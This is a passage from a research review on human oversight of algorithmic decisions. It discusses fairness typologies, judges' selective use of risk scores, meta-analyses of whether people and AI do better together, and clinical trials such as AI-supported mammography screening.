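The same four researchers, Teodorescu, Morse, Awwad and Kane, developed the idea of oversight further in *Failures of Fairness in Automation Require a Deeper Understanding of Human-ML Augmentation* (2021), a conceptual paper that proposes categories and research questions and does not report an experiment. They argue that automated approaches to fairness often fail in complex situations, and that the right kind of human involvement depends on whether a machine or a person makes the final decision and on how complex the fairness criteria are. Combining these two factors gives four types, which Boston College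 illustrates with these examples.

| Type | Final decision | Fairness criteria | Example | Who steps in, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive oversight | Machine | Simple | Identity checks for loans | Managers, after seeing the outcomes |
| Proactive oversight | Machine | Complex | Content filtering on social media | People who vet the feedback that guides the model |
| Informed reliance | Person | Simple | AI-assisted skin examination | The doctor, during the diagnosis, having learned about the tool's bias beforehand |
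| Supervised reliance | Person | Complex | Scoring of video interviews | A manager or a second automated system, after the recommendation |

Under reactive and proactive oversight, nobody has to act before the output takes effect. Both are therefore automation in the sense used here, although the paper calls all four types augmentation.

**Reactive oversight.** A financial technology company uses a model to verify the identity of people applying for loans, and someone examines the results. If the results don't routinely comply with the rules against bias, managers give the developers clearer fairness objectives. By then the model has already rejected some applicants. A difference in error rates may also be hard to detect in a small group. Suppose the model wrongly rejects 2% of genuine applicants in general but 4% in one minority. Among 200 genuine applicants from that minority, the expected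 number of wrong rejections would be eight instead of four. Chance alone would produce eight or more about 5% of the time even if the minority's true rate were also 2%.

**Proactive oversight.** A social media filter can reflect its developers' opinions and so create what the researchers call "ideological echo chambers". Users can also manipulate it by flooding the platform with their own views. The researchers want people to vet the feedback and steer the model towards agreed standards of right and wrong. But users may not agree on any standards, as the earlier example of toxic comments showed. The people vetting the feedback could then replace the developers' opinions with their own.

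**Informed reliance.** A family doctor photographs a bump on a patient's skin, and an app assesses whether the patient needs to see a specialist. If the app's training images mostly showed white patients, it may do worse on darker skin. The proposed remedy is to teach doctors how the app may be systematically unfair.

Suppose a doctor knows that the app is right for 90% of patients with light skin and 75% of those with dark skin. Under the condition for useful review, overruling the app helps patients with light skin only if the doctor's correction rate is more than nine times their spoiling rate. For patients with dark skin, it only has to be more than three times as high, so the doctor should be more willing to overrule the app for them. However, these figures don't show which assessments are wrong, and a doctor who also learned mainly from pictures of light skin may miss the same cases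 as the app.

**Supervised reliance.** A platform scores job candidates on their behaviour in video interviews, and an employer uses the scores to decide whom to hire. The employer may suspect that the scores are skewed but be unable to find out how. For example, if most of the employer's staff are men, the platform may have learned to recommend men. The researchers suggest that managers or other automated systems double-check the recommendations.

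Managers' own assessments can be a poor standard for judging the machine. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring*, compared automated and human assessments of the same video interviews. They found that human graders can differ systematically, and that a machine-learning tool can correct for some of the differences if someone measures them when training it. An automated check might also help managers directly. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that alerts the overseer to possible problems with a system's outputs, though it would still need a suitable interface and tests with users.

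The typology usefully shows that a person can intervene at very different points. Its weakest part is the distinction between simple and complex criteria. An identity check has a clear right answer, so comparing error rates between groups may be enough. Fairness criteria for a loan decision conflict whenever the groups default at different rates, even though the decision can look as simple as an identity check. A bank that checked its lending afterwards against a single criterion might not realise that it had chosen between conflicting criteria.

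The remedies also mostly rely on people to correct a machine. They work only if those people are less biased than the machine, or at least biased in a different way.

### How a fair model can lead to unfair decisions

Human review can reduce a model's errors and still make outcomes less equal between groups. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 10 of every 100 creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. Loan officers review the refusals and reverse six of the wrong ones in the first group but only two in the second. No creditworthy applicant is worse off than under the model alone, but the second group now has eight wrong refusals per 100 creditworthy applicants, while the first has four.

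In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) examine when what they call selective compliance with an algorithm's advice could make a person's decisions less fair than they were without it. For example, suppose a judge working alone gives reduced sentences to 60% of low-risk white defendants and 40% of low-risk Black defendants. An algorithm then recommends reduced sentences for 70% of both groups. If the judge follows it only for white defendants, the rates become 70% and 40%, and the gap grows from 20 percentage points to 30.

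If the algorithm recommended reduced sentences for 50% of both groups instead, the gap couldn't grow. Following it for only one group would narrow the gap to 10 points, following it for both would close it, and ignoring it would leave the gap at 20. Ge and colleagues prove that advice is safe against every pattern of selective compliance exactly when it meets three conditions:

- It never treats a type of defendant in the disadvantaged group less favourably than the judge would have.
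- It never treats a type of defendant in the advantaged group more favourably than the judge would have.
- Its own gap between the groups is no larger than the judge's.

This protection can rule out accurate advice. If a judge is too harsh on some white defendants, the algorithm must not recommend more leniency for them, even when it correctly predicts that they are low-risk. If the judge is already perfectly fair, the only safe algorithm is one that copies the judge. Ge and colleagues also show that in some settings no algorithm can be at once safe in this sense, fair by itself, and at least as accurate as the judge. In those settings, an organisation may do better with advice that would be unfair if it took effect automatically.

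A person's beliefs can undo a model's fairness even if they use its advice the same way for everyone. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models a decision-maker who overestimates the difference between two groups. Suppose a loan officer believes that applicants from group A are 10 percentage points more likely to default than otherwise similar applicants from group B, when the real difference is 2 points. The table shows the average difference in assigned risk between the two groups if the officer gives the model's data three times as much weight as their own belief.

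| | Score ignores the group | Score takes the group into account |
|---|---|---|
| The score decides | 0 points | 2 points |
| The officer decides after seeing the score | 10 points | 4 points |

A score that ignores the group gives the officer no information about the difference between groups, so the officer's mistaken belief does not change. Including the group in the score gives the officer evidence against the belief and reduces its effect: (1 × 10 + 3 × 2) / 4 = 4. Leaving out the group therefore produces the smallest gap when decisions follow the score and the largest when the officer decides. The result depends on the officer being willing to revise the belief and on the model having enough data.

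Morse and colleagues, by contrast, advise against ever using a protected characteristic as a predictor in a model. That makes more sense for automation than for AI advice. However, Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other reasons to leave such characteristics out, and the law may require it.

Gillis and colleagues tested their model in an experiment with 1,241 online participants, who estimated how well other people had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, along with the average score of a comparison group, and earned more for accurate estimates. For some participants the comparison group included both men and women, while for others it included only people of the test-taker's gender. Women had done better than men on average.

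After the researchers weighted the profiles to match the original test-takers, participants who saw mixed averages rated men higher than women, while those who saw separate averages rated them about equally. But the cause differed somewhat from the one in the model. When the men and women had the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw mixed averages rated them about equally, and those who saw separate averages rated women higher. The separate averages made the ratings more accurate but widened the gap between otherwise similar men and women. So even here, whether they made the ratings fairer depends on the definition of fairness. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

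### Judges who read the same score differently

Kentucky has used risk scores in bail decisions since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes what happened when a new law in June 2011 recommended release without money bail for every defendant with a low or moderate score. Judges already knew whether a defendant's score counted as low, moderate or high risk. In the months before the change, 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail.

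The economist Alex Albright compared defendants just below the boundary between moderate and high risk with those just above it. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% just below the boundary and made no difference just above it. The scores hadn't changed, so Albright concludes that judges became more lenient because the legislature would now share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

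Judges did not extend this leniency equally. Ge and colleagues report that Albright (2019) found judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for otherwise similar white defendants, which increased racial disparities in initial bail decisions. The researcher Megan Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for a white defendant and higher risk for a Black one.

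Virginia gave its judges a risk tool in July 2002 to help them keep low-risk people convicted of serious crimes out of prison. Ge and colleagues summarise a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that the tool did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. Judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants who had high-risk scores than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

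These are real decisions with serious consequences, so they are stronger evidence than estimates of strangers' maths scores. They don't prove that judges were consciously prejudiced, since judges also see facts that the score and the court records leave out. Some of those facts are good reasons to overrule a score. Kentucky's tool counted the lack of a permanent address against defendants, but a manager at the Bail Project, which helps people awaiting trial, told The Intercept that its homeless clients return to court when they have its support. A judge who knew this could correct an unfair score, but not if overrides were banned.

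Ge and colleagues used the Virginia records to simulate other kinds of advice. They estimated how each judge sentenced before the tool arrived and when each judge followed it afterwards, then calculated the results for 170 judges. With the most accurate algorithm, 54% of judges became less fair than they had been without advice. With an algorithm that was fair on its own, fairness improved on average, but 14% of judges became less fair and 27% became less accurate. With advice designed not to reduce fairness even if judges followed it selectively, only two judges became slightly less fair.

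The data are unusual because the state had released more than 99% of the eligible defendants by 2010. The researchers therefore knew for nearly all of them whether they reoffended, and selective labels were not a serious problem. The simulation assumes that judges would have followed different advice in the same pattern as they followed the real tool's advice. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, but it does depend on correctly estimating how judges would decide alone.

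*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2019 laboratory experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to make decisions about defendants awaiting trial. In some conditions, seeing a risk score widened the racial disparity in their decisions. The book attributes this to participants anchoring on the score and so reproducing the model's pattern. If that is right, following a score too closely can cause unfairness, as following it selectively can.

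### Has oversight made decisions fairer?

Many people are more confident that human reviewers reduce bias than the evidence warrants. Corrêa (2025) notes that in some settings people largely perceive human responsibility as leading to fairer outcomes, but this doesn't show that the outcomes are fairer. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) reports that past studies called augmentation the most promising path to fairness, but questions whether adding a person is enough. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which examines ways to reduce discrimination by AI, describes the effects of human involvement as mixed.

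Reviewers do use their discretion well in some studies. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one in which experienced child protection screeners coped with erroneous risk scores because they were trained to interpret the raw information themselves. This is encouraging for accuracy, but catching errors does not necessarily reduce a gap between groups, as the loan officer example showed. Field evidence from child protection and microlending, discussed later, is more directly relevant to whether human oversight reduces such gaps.

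Researchers have also paid little attention to correcting the biases that people bring. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a survey of methods for making machine learning fairer, found no papers with techniques for addressing biases that come from including people in the system. The compliance-safe advice that Ge and colleagues propose is one attempt at such a technique.

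None of this directly tests Teodorescu and colleagues' typology. Their distinctive claim is that different situations need different oversight, so a test would have to compare the same kinds of oversight in more than one situation. For example, researchers could ask recruiters to assess candidates with a tool that underrates women. They would brief some recruiters about the flaw (informed reliance) and have a second person check the tool's recommendations to the others (supervised reliance). In a simple version, the tool would underrate all women by the same amount. In a complex version, its bias would vary with age and occupation, and nobody would know the pattern. If the typology is right, the briefing should be enough in the simple version but not in the complex one.

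The researchers would need to choose a fairness criterion in advance and know the right answer for every candidate. They would also need results for recruiters alone and the tool alone, and separate correction and spoiling rates for men and women. Without separate rates, a review that helped mainly men could look like a success.

Reactive and proactive oversight would be harder to test. Vetting the feedback changes the model, and so every decision it makes, which means that thousands of filtered posts from one platform would still count as a single trial. Researchers would have to train many models, randomly assign each to one kind of oversight, and compare the results.

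No published experiment appears to have compared all four types in this way. The experiment by Gillis and colleagues varied the information in the advice, not the oversight. The studies of Kentucky and Virginia examined what happened when judges received a recommendation or a score, but did not compare ways of preparing judges or checking their decisions.

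## What the pooled experiments show

Individual experiments give conflicting results on whether people and AI do better together. Radiologists reading knee scans did worse than the AI they consulted, while people identifying objects in distorted photographs with AI help did better than either people or AI alone. A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate the average result and look for what makes the results differ.

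The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues is the main one on this subject. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure how well people alone, the AI alone, and the two together performed. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so the review contains 370 comparisons.

### Putting different tasks on one scale

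One experiment may count correct diagnoses while another measures errors in dollars. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a multiple of how much scores vary from person to person:

g = (average score together − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The calculation also includes a small correction for small samples. Suppose loan officers get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an AI adviser raises the average to 75%, g is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A negative g means the combination did worse than the baseline.

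Hedges' g can't be converted directly into the number of errors avoided. People's scores are noisier when each person judges only a few cases, which makes the standard deviation larger and g smaller. Some experiments in the review used 15 images and others used up to 500. If people's true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a five-point improvement gives a g of about 0.4 when each person judges 15 cases and about 0.9 when each judges 500.

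### Who was stronger alone

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The typical combination therefore did not achieve complementarity, which requires doing better than both.

| | Comparisons | g against the better of the two | g against people alone |
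|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
| People stronger alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

Results varied widely around the average. The person and the AI together did better than either alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. The underlying effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system.

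The average also depends on which tasks researchers chose to study. The AI was stronger than the people in about two-thirds of the comparisons. If it had been stronger in only half, and the results had stayed the same both where the AI was stronger and where people were, the average would have been close to zero.

The condition for useful review explains much of the difference between the two groups, because a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. Another reason, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from a 2023 paper by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for both.

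| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

With the AI at 73% accuracy in both tasks, the correction rate has to be more than 2.7 times the spoiling rate for people with the AI to beat the AI alone. People met this condition with the birds but not with the reviews, so the AI's accuracy can't explain the difference. This doesn't show that people judged the AI's advice better with the birds, because they also knew more of the answers themselves. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have correctly judged 81% of the birds it got wrong, but only 55% of the reviews it got wrong.

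Combinations of people and AI did better on creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, than on decision tasks, where they choose among options or give a number. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks could be chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks suit combinations because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine work to the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no clear difference on average.

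More than 95% of the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The review is therefore mainly evidence about AI advice, and says little about deferral or other ways of dividing the work. Only three experiments divided it in advance, with mixed results:

- Physical therapists gave an AI feedback on its analysis of each patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the feedback and 75% for the therapists alone.
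- An AI classified the images it expected to judge better than a person would and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- People edited summaries written by an AI. The results scored 5.5 out of 7 for quality, better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 people achieved by writing the summaries themselves.

The gain over people alone may be overstated. Gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern when they compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone.

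### Did people have a chance to learn?

In most of these experiments, participants were new to the AI model, whereas a loan officer might use the same one for years. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers to see what participants could have learned. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case.

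Those ten studies supplied 98 of the 370 comparisons. Their average g against the better of the two was 0.12, compared with −0.17 without feedback, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when there was no feedback (g = −0.31) and a gain when there was (g = 0.30), although the estimate of the gain comes from 24 comparisons and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

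Berger and colleagues think an explanation helps people only if they can find out when to believe it. An officer who reads that the model refused an applicant because of frequent job changes can't tell whether that is a good reason, but might be able to after seeing how 50 such applicants turned out. This would also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall benefit from explanations, since most of the studies they pooled gave people no way to check the explanations.

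The evidence is correlational, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. None of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the better results in studies with feedback may have some other cause. The result kept the same direction when the researchers allowed for other features of the studies one at a time, but ten studies are too few to rule out a combination of them. Most papers also reported only average performance over the whole session, which could hide improvement towards the end.

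Experiments that did vary feedback are less encouraging. Feedback didn't help Fügener's participants decide which images to hand to the AI, and it made Dietvorst's participants less willing to use a model that was more accurate than they were. Feedback seems to help only when it gives people signals for telling the AI's good answers from its bad ones. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had records of every case, participants learned to follow a better AI only when such signals were available.

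Even if feedback works, a bank would struggle to provide it, because loan outcomes come late or not at all. The bank could have officers practise on old cases with known outcomes, but those cases would all come from applicants it had accepted.

### Could people have found the right answer?

*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can fairly conclude that people rely on AI too much only if participants had enough information to work out, at least in principle, the best decision. Many researchers draw that conclusion when they see people follow wrong advice.

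In a hypothetical study, participants decide whether to book flights and lose money for each flight they wrongly book or avoid. An AI predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and participants know that it is right 80% of the time. Nobody tells them how often flights are delayed.

That missing number can change the right decision. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a warning is right 80% of the time, and people should avoid the flight. If only 10% are delayed, the AI will give 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones for every 100 flights, so a warning is right only 31% of the time and people should book anyway. A participant who ignores the AI might be biased against it, or might have sensibly guessed that delays are rare. In the invented study, the screen also shows the AI's confidence, but the description is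 too vague to settle the question.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 published studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. Their standard applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information, by that standard, in at least one condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers paid participants according to one measure but judged them by another.

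This is a strong objection to many claims about automation bias and algorithm aversion, but a weaker one to the pooled averages. If people with an AI got 69% of hotel reviews right and the AI alone got 73%, the combination made more errors, whatever the participants knew. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed randomised experiment can show that access to an AI changed people's accuracy. But such an experiment can't show that people used the AI badly, or that professionals who know how often loans default would make the same mistakes.

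*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that access to an AI can never make an ideal decision-maker worse, provided they know exactly how the AI's answers, their own information and the truth are related. The paper concludes that any failure must come from how people use the advice, but few participants in the experiments had anything close to that knowledge. Byun and Wilder show that without it, even a rational person may be unable to use the AI in a way that guarantees an improvement.

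### Is complementarity the right thing to measure?

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they do better together than either does alone. By that standard, a pair that gets 64% of cases right succeeds if the person alone gets 60% and the AI 62%, while a pair that gets 98% right fails if the AI alone gets 98.5%. Most patients would prefer the second pair. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) raises this problem among several others. Complementarity can be checked only once the right answers are known, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI on the current patient. It also leaves out how large the gain is, how much time and effort it takes, and whether some groups of patients are worse off.

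They propose treating a record of complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence that it stays accurate after software updates and that the people involved are competent. This seems right for a patient or regulator deciding whether to accept a result. But an organisation choosing between review and automation still has to compare people and AI together with the AI alone, even if it then decides that fairness or accountability justifies some extra errors.

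### Experiments with language models

The 2024 review covers papers only up to June 2023, so its experiments predate current models, and most of them did not involve generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers built a meta-analysis of generative AI that updates itself. AI agents find and select the papers and extract the numbers. The October 2026 run contains 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review.

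| | 2024 review | AutoAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern is the same, but the second row of the new analysis is based on much less data, because only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. Most researchers still test only whether AI helps people, so an organisation can't learn from their results whether it needs the people.

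The loss may look larger than in 2024 by chance, since the margins of error overlap. It could also grow without people getting worse at using AI, because as models improve, the AI is stronger than the person on more tasks, and adding a person to those tasks has tended to lower performance. If the AI had been stronger in 90% of the 2024 comparisons instead of two-thirds, with the same results in each group, the average would have been about −0.44.

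Combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of the task did better against both baselines. This fits the evidence for deferral, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such experiments may differ in other ways. The automated method also adds some uncertainty. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of the initial screening decisions and 83% of the final ones, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed work, so it will tend to lag behind the newest models.

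People can ask a language model questions and argue with it, which may work better than receiving a single recommendation. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a chatbot. Alone, people got 55.5% right, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71%, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, got 39%. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama raised it by 16. People working with either model did better than that model alone and better than people alone.

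They also improved on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, so they weren't just copying it. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to the experiment by Bansal and his colleagues, in which people saw the AI's answer and sometimes an explanation but couldn't reply. There, people with advice did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The analysis also weakens one of that experiment's original results, because the advantage of people and AI together on the law school questions may not extend beyond the questions the researchers picked.

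This suggests that conversation helps people resist an AI's mistakes, but the two experiments also used different tasks, models and participants. A fair test would use the same model for everyone and randomly assign people to either talk with it or see a fixed recommendation from it.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that the people who did best alone weren't always the ones who did best with AI. At least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with the AI was unrelated to their ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at working out what information the chatbot had benefited more from using it. A bank that picks its most accurate loan officers as reviewers may therefore miss some of the people who would work best with AI.

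### An experiment where people added something

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found complementarity in a task that is closer to ordinary work than a quiz is. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of fashion products, using real sales data from H&M. In each period they decided how much to order, without knowing future demand or exactly when deliveries would arrive. Their score was their profit as a share of what they would have earned by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

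| Who places the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula | 0.376 |
| A person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model that sees the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| A person who sees both recommendations and the model's reasons | 0.534 |
| A language model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People with the language model's advice did better than either the model alone or people without that advice. The "people alone" in the second row did have the formula's help, but many companies already work that way. Moving the person into an occasional advisory role removed the benefit.

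A higher average doesn't prove that anyone beat both their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose one person would score 40 alone, another 60, and the AI 50. If the weaker person copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they average 55, which beats both the AI's score and their average alone, each 50. But neither person has beaten the better of their own solo score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues prove a formula for the smallest share of people who must have done so, given the spread of scores with and without the AI. For the three products, that share was 60%, 30% and 36%, with wide margins of error. The average individual gain was clear for only one product.

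People helped mainly by noticing what the language model had missed. In one version of the task, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way and so recommended ordering too little. The language model sometimes followed this recommendation, and people then ordered more. They also reacted to sudden jumps in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer.

The task had several features that earlier evidence suggests would help. The person and the model were about equally good alone, participants saw actual demand after every order, and the model gave reasons they could compare with the sales record. The experiment can't show which of these mattered. The result also probably won't last if the model improves and people don't. In the fact-checking study described earlier, replacing GPT-4o with a 2026 model removed nearly all of the predicted gain from involving people.

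### Clinicians and language models

Medicine has many trials of language models but few that a meta-analysis can combine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a model. Only two could be pooled for diagnostic accuracy. They gave a pooled estimate that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without one, but the confidence interval, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt.

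Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together showed a gain of 4.9 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant, but Wang and colleagues calculate that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Clinicians saved no time on average. The quality of their documentation improved, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with it did not always do better than the model did.

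## Evidence from clinics, child protection and finance

Hospitals, child-protection hotlines and lenders already use AI, and several studies have tested ways of involving their staff in the decisions. Some followed real patients and families, while others gave professionals past or simulated cases.

### Letting the AI decide how many people look

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast-screening programme. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. Lund University says the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never decided a case alone.

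Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table is based on three summaries of the trial: The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) and an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening.

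| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found about 80% of the cancers diagnosed before the next screening round, against 74% without it. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, from 200 readings per 100 scans to roughly 112. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the trial was too small to show that AI support was better.

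Based on the rates, the AI group had about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 64 or so would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. But harmless cancers also tend to be small, so results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

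MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can replace many second readings with AI without missing more cancers. The trial can't show what the remaining radiologists add, because no group had its scans read by the AI alone. It also can't separate the effect of the AI's routing of scans from the effect of its marks on them.

Routing by score can leave only one reader for scans from women whose cancer appears before their next screening, and a better model may not fix this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the version used in MASAI to past Norwegian scans. That version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of the interval cancers, which appeared later. Under the Swedish rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have had just one reader. A newer version gave the top score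 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but its share of interval cancers was almost unchanged at 44.5%. Some of these interval cancers may not have been visible on the scan.

### Showing radiologists the AI's estimate

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had professional radiologists assess past patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with or without probabilities that an AI had estimated from the image alone, and with or without the patient's clinical history.

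The radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history. Seeing the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of them. Confident estimates tended to improve the radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain ones tended to reduce it.

The researchers trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as separate evidence although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each estimate a 75% chance of pneumonia, in a group of patients where half have it. The combined probability is 90% if their evidence is independent, but still 75% if both estimates are based on the same shadow on the image. A radiologist who counts that shadow twice becomes too sure of the diagnosis.

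The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's estimate. The radiologists could contribute information from the clinical history, but showing them the AI's estimate was a poor way to combine the two.

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) used a formula to combine 40,762 diagnoses by physicians, covering 2,133 written cases, with the answers of five language models. The physicians had not seen the models' answers. Groups of physicians and models together were more accurate than single physicians, groups of physicians, single models and groups of models.

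The physicians and the models had read the same descriptions, so the physicians contributed by making different mistakes from the models, not by having extra information about the patient. This is good evidence for pooling separate judgements, but weaker evidence about current practice, because newer models make fewer mistakes for physicians to offset and few hospitals ask several physicians to diagnose each patient independently.

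### When the AI is far ahead

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced results for MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors. It worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians 47%.

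A gap this large leaves little room for physicians to improve on the AI by overruling it. If the errors of the AI and the physicians with references were independent, 100 cases would divide like this:

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | 38 |
| Only the AI right | 53 | 42 |
| Only the physician right | 6 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 11 | 11 |

Someone who picked the right answer whenever either the physician or the AI had it would raise accuracy on the very hard cases from 83% to 89%. A physician who overruled the AI every time they disagreed would lower it to 36%.

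Physicians would have to be very selective about overriding the AI to improve on its accuracy. Because the AI is right 83% of the time, the share of its errors they correct must be more than 4.9 times the share of its right diagnoses they spoil. Suppose a physician corrects every AI error they would have avoided alone, which is 36% of the AI's errors. They can then spoil no more than about 7% of its right diagnoses. Working alone, they would have missed 64% of those diagnoses, so they would have to accept the AI's answer in almost nine out of ten cases where it was right and they would have been wrong.

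This calculation may underestimate physicians who see the AI's answer, since recognising a right diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it. The comparison did not include physicians working with the AI, so it doesn't measure how good their overrides would be. A hospital that encouraged physicians to go with their own judgement on cases like these would probably add errors. It could still ask them to intervene when a diagnosis contradicts a test result, or when the AI has plainly misread the file.

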